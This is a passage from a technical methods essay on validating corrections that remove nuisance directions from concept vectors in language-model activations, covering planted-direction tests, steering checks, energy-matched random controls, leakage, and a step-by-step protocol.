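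We could also test the correction on a direction we plant ourselves. We would start with real activations from neutral texts, half of them set at sea, and label 75% of the sea texts and 25% of the land texts +1, and the rest −1. We would then choose a vector d, add it to the activations labelled +1 and subtract it from the others. This creates an artificial concept that we know is encoded along d, while keeping the real nuisance variation between sea and land texts. We can then run the whole correction and compare the result with d. Repeating this with d at different angles to the nuisance would show how much overlap the method tolerates.

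Doumanoglou and colleagues could compare their directions with the true ones because they generated all their data. Adding d to real activations would also make the true direction known, and the nuisance variation would be real instead of simulated. The caution about spikes applies here too, because a real concept may interact with its context in ways that an added vector doesn't.

Varying the amount of a known signal shows how sensitive a readout is to it. *CREG* (2026), a study of how vision-language models locate objects, did this with artificial maps of the image regions that influence a model. Each map mixed a signal at the object's true position with a second signal at 90° to it. The method's readout followed the second signal in 63% of cases when that signal made up 30% of the mix, and in 88% when it made up 50%. Weak results on real maps were therefore not simply due to an insensitive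 readout. A concept direction for fear needs the same check before anyone concludes from a low score that a text contains no fear.

### Testing the part that a correction removes

The part of a direction that a correction removes is also a vector, so we can use it as a probe and steer with it. In the running example, projecting b out of (1.1, 0.8) removes (1.1, 0), which points exactly along the nuisance. Because a and b overlap, this removed part still ranks a frightening story above a calm one 75% of the time on noiseless texts with fear and the sea balanced. The part that a good correction removes can therefore still predict the concept.

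Steering with the removed part is a better test of whether the correction removed something it shouldn't have. In the mixture model, adding (1.1, 0) moves a story to sea and leaves its fear unchanged. If we had instead removed the direction b + ra, or (1.3, 0.4), which contains some of the concept, adding that vector would also make the story more frightening. If steering with the removed part alone produces fear, the supposed nuisance directions probably contain fear, though later layers could also link the nuisance to fear.

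Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, removed a component that mattered. They tested steering vectors for behaviours such as mentioning dogs, using emojis and refusing requests. Vectors taken just before the model produces the behaviour, at what they call the execution boundary, generally worked better than averages over answers that already show it. To see why the averages work at all, Ye and colleagues found the main direction of difference between positive and negative examples at the boundary. They then projected it out of the averaged vectors. Steering success fell in all three models:

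| Model | Answer only, before | After | Prompt and answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.1% | 20.8% | 52.1% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.9% | 8.7% | 23.1% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3% | 12.3% | 52.7% | 33.4% |

The loss was 8 to 22 percentage points for vectors averaged over prompt and answer, and 3 to 7 points for vectors from answers alone. Removing this component eliminated 26 to 41% of the steering success, though a researcher might have dismissed it as an effect of the model's position in the text. The component probably contains some of the target behaviour's own direction, because it came from examples of that behaviour, so the result doesn't show that it contains only preparation to act.

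Another subtraction in the same study helped. Ye and colleagues ran the final question and the start of the answer through the model again without the instructions and examples that call for the behaviour, much as a chemist measures a blank. Subtracting the activation from this run raised Gemma's success with a mean vector to 86%, compared with 60% for subtracting ordinary negative examples. The corrected activation had a cosine of only 0.24 with the original. A correction can therefore change an activation drastically and still improve steering, so the amount removed does not reliably indicate how much harm the correction did.

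A third option is to swap parts of vectors between examples. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies whether models detect concept vectors that researchers add to their activations. It splits each vector into a component along one direction and a remainder. The direction is the average difference between the vectors of concepts the model detects and those it misses. For missed concepts, replacing the component with one from a detected concept raised the detection rate from 8.8% to 34.2%, and replacing the remainder raised it to 32.8%. Both parts mattered about equally, so a filter that kept only one would have removed much of the information that affects detection.

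We could test a correction by swapping the part it removes between frightening and calm stories and measuring how the model continues them. We would then do the same with the part it keeps. If the correction is good, fear in the output should follow the part it keeps.

### Random changes of the same size

Performance may drop after a removal only because the model tolerates any disturbance badly, so we need to compare the drop with the effect of an arbitrary change. Researchers usually compare removing k chosen directions with removing k random ones, a *rank-matched* control. This comparison can be too easy because activations vary much more along some directions than others, so removing random directions may change the activations less. An *energy-matched* control also matches the squared length of the change.

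Khan and colleagues removed the seven-dimensional space spanned by the eight emotion directions from their Qwen2.5 models' activations for 600 tweets. The smaller model's accuracy in classifying sentiment fell by 9.33 percentage points, from 87.2% to 77.8%. Removing seven random directions lowered it by only 0.78 points. But removing the emotion space changed the activations by 4.66% of their squared length, compared with 0.77% for the random directions.

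They therefore removed only a fraction β of the emotion component, choosing β separately for each tweet so that the emotion and random removals changed it by the same squared length. Since the squared length of the change is proportional to β², a typical β must be about √(0.77/4.66), or 0.4. The loss from removing emotion was then 2.39 points larger than the loss from the random removal, with a 95% interval from 1.21 to 3.67. In the larger model, the extra loss was 1.10 points. So the emotion directions matter more than random ones for tweets, but by much less than the first comparison suggests.

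The result was weaker for film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, with extra losses of 0.66 and 0.57 points. Khan and colleagues made eight comparisons, so they adjusted the p-values with Holm's method, which guards against chance findings when there are many tests. All four effects on tweets remained significant, two of them narrowly, but none of the four effects on film reviews did.

Cleaning the directions with neutral text hardly changed the extra losses on tweets (2.23 and 1.19 points). As with the sentiment probes, a test that uses all the emotion directions at once can't show whether cleaning improved any one of them.

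Even energy-matched random directions are a weak control. They mostly point where activations hardly vary and where a change may have little effect on later layers. Khan and colleagues recommend controls aligned with the data. Shuffling the concept labels and recomputing the difference of means gives one such control. The resulting vector has no systematic link to the concept, but it tends to point where activations vary most.

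When we correct a vector instead of an activation, a random control should turn the vector by the same angle as the correction. The neutral-text projection in Hollowell's replication removed 18% of the vectors' squared length, which turns a typical vector by 25°. We can compare the corrected vector with copies of the raw vector turned by 25° in many random directions. A random turn of this size reduces the vector's component along any fixed direction by about 9%, so a correction that leaves detection unchanged still does slightly better than the controls. We could also remove the main components of unrelated text, such as recipes. If this works as well as using carefully matched neutral stories, matching the stories did not improve the correction.

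Steering tests should use control vectors of the same length as the vector being tested. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, built a vector from positive and negative passages and projected out ten components of neutral text. They added the vector while models wrote about one of two meaningless "zones", then turned it off and asked the models to choose a zone. The vector shifted the choices, while random vectors of equal length had much smaller effects, centred near zero. This shows that valence matters, not just the vector's length. Showing that the projection helped would also require a comparison with the unprojected vector.

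### Changing only a number

A direction might respond to frightening words instead of frightening situations. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with prompts in which only a number changes, such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", where X ranged from safe to dangerous doses. They measured the emotion scores just before Claude's reply, at the colon after "Assistant". The scores varied with the number, which they take as evidence that the vectors respond to the prompt's meaning rather than its surface features.

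This is good evidence that the vectors contain more than topic, length or style, because none of those changes between doses. It is less clear that the vectors are unaffected by the size of the number itself. A stricter test would add prompts in which a larger number is safer, such as the hours of oxygen left in a submarine. If the fear score rises as the dose increases and falls as the hours of oxygen increase, a general response to large numbers can't explain both results.

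The templates test whether a direction responds to the concept, but a confounded direction can also pass. In the running example, changing fear while keeping the setting the same moves the score along (1.1, 0.8) by 1.3y, which doesn't reveal the confound. That may be why results like these look similar with raw and corrected vectors. We therefore also need rewrites that change only the nuisance.

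A quicker check is to list the tokens that a direction promotes when passed through the model's output step. For a concept about programming with dates, the difference of means in the Qwen model that Xenos and colleagues tested promoted "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests". The filtered direction promoted "=datetime", "_utc" and ".strftime". The second list clearly fits the concept better, but this is one of only two examples, both chosen as illustrations. Like the templates, this check can't rule out a confound, even when the tokens look sensible.

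### Keeping the test data out of the correction

As with the label filters, all these tests can give results that are too good if the test data helped to build the correction, a problem called *leakage*. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for detecting leakage in biomedical studies, treats as leakage any data transformation whose settings come from outside the training set. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised pre-processing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) showed that even transformations that use no labels, which researchers are especially likely to regard as harmless cleaning, can considerably bias the estimated performance in either direction.

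A nuisance subspace is particularly easy to overfit. Suppose we have three versions of each of 100 passages, which gives 200 independent differences, and we project out all of them. The activations for the three versions of each passage then become identical, so the measured response to the nuisance is zero on these passages. This would happen even if the versions differed only by random changes of wording. On new passages, projecting out 200 directions from activations with 4,096 entries would remove only about 5% of such random variation.

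To prevent this, all versions of a passage must go into the same set. Jiang and colleagues followed this rule by using separate apples for the calibration, the temperature differences and the test. Khan and colleagues removed any neutral comments that overlapped with the comments they used to find or validate the emotion directions.

Leakage can also occur when settings are chosen by their error on the test data. Jiang and colleagues calculated the temperature differences in three ways, subtracting the spectra at 5, 15 or 30 °C. They report the combination of method and number of components with the lowest error, and describe no separate tuning set. The best result removed 20 components and had a typical error of 0.489 percentage points, while the other two methods gave 0.651 and 0.570. The best error is slightly below the 0.494 of the uncorrected calibration at constant temperature. This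 may be because the test apples were different, or because the reported error is too optimistic.

Steering studies have the same problem when they report the best result from many layers and strengths. Ye and colleagues report their main results this way, but they also ran a test in which they chose the settings on some of the questions and evaluated on the rest, repeating this over five random splits. Vectors from the execution boundary still did better than vectors averaged over answers.

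### A protocol

The number of components to remove deserves a test of its own. Berg and Kaiser removed ten, and Sofroniew and colleagues removed enough to explain half the variance of neutral text, but neither rule takes account of how much of the concept goes with them. The following procedure varies that number and keeps the final test separate:

1. Decide whether the direction is for detection or steering, which nuisances matter and how much loss of signal is acceptable.
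2. Divide the passages into four sets, for finding the concept direction, finding the nuisance directions, tuning and final testing. Reserve some nuisance levels, and if possible one source of texts, for the final test.
3. Compute the raw direction. If there are enough labels, also compute a direction from balanced data, because it may need no further correction.
4. Remove 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 nuisance components. Each time, use the tuning set to measure the length left, the response to the nuisance and the response to planted sentences relative to the noise. For steering, measure both concept and nuisance in the output.
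5. Choose the smallest number beyond which the response to the nuisance stops falling, as long as the loss of signal is acceptable.
6. Repeat the measurements with the random turns, the components of unrelated text and the removed part on its own.
7. Run the final test once, on the raw, balanced and corrected directions, and report all three.

In step 4, the response to the nuisance should fall quickly and then level off. After that, removing more components should reduce the signal very little, since 64 random directions contain on average only 1.6% of the squared length of a vector with 4,096 entries. If the signal falls much faster than this, the later components probably contain part of the concept.

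Before starting, it also helps to write down which results would count against the correction:

| Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| The score still moves with the nuisance at new levels | Too few directions removed, or a nonlinear effect |
| The score moves with the nuisance in the opposite direction | The estimated nuisance direction contains some of the concept |
| The response to planted sentences falls to the level of the noise | Concept and nuisance overlap too much, or too many directions removed |
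| Steering with the removed part produces the concept | The removed directions contain the concept |
| Steering pushes the nuisance below its normal level | A projected direction where the encoding direction was needed |
| Random turns of the same angle do as well | Any gain did not come from removing the nuisance |
| The raw or balanced direction does as well | The correction was unnecessary |

A direction that passes still needs checking while it is in use. The near-infrared guidelines call for a new validation when measuring conditions change. For a probe, such changes would include further training of the model or a new prompt format. The guidelines also recommend checking 5 to 10 samples a week against the reference method. They treat nine differences in a row on the same side of zero as a warning, because without bias the chance of this in any given set of nine is only 1 in 256.
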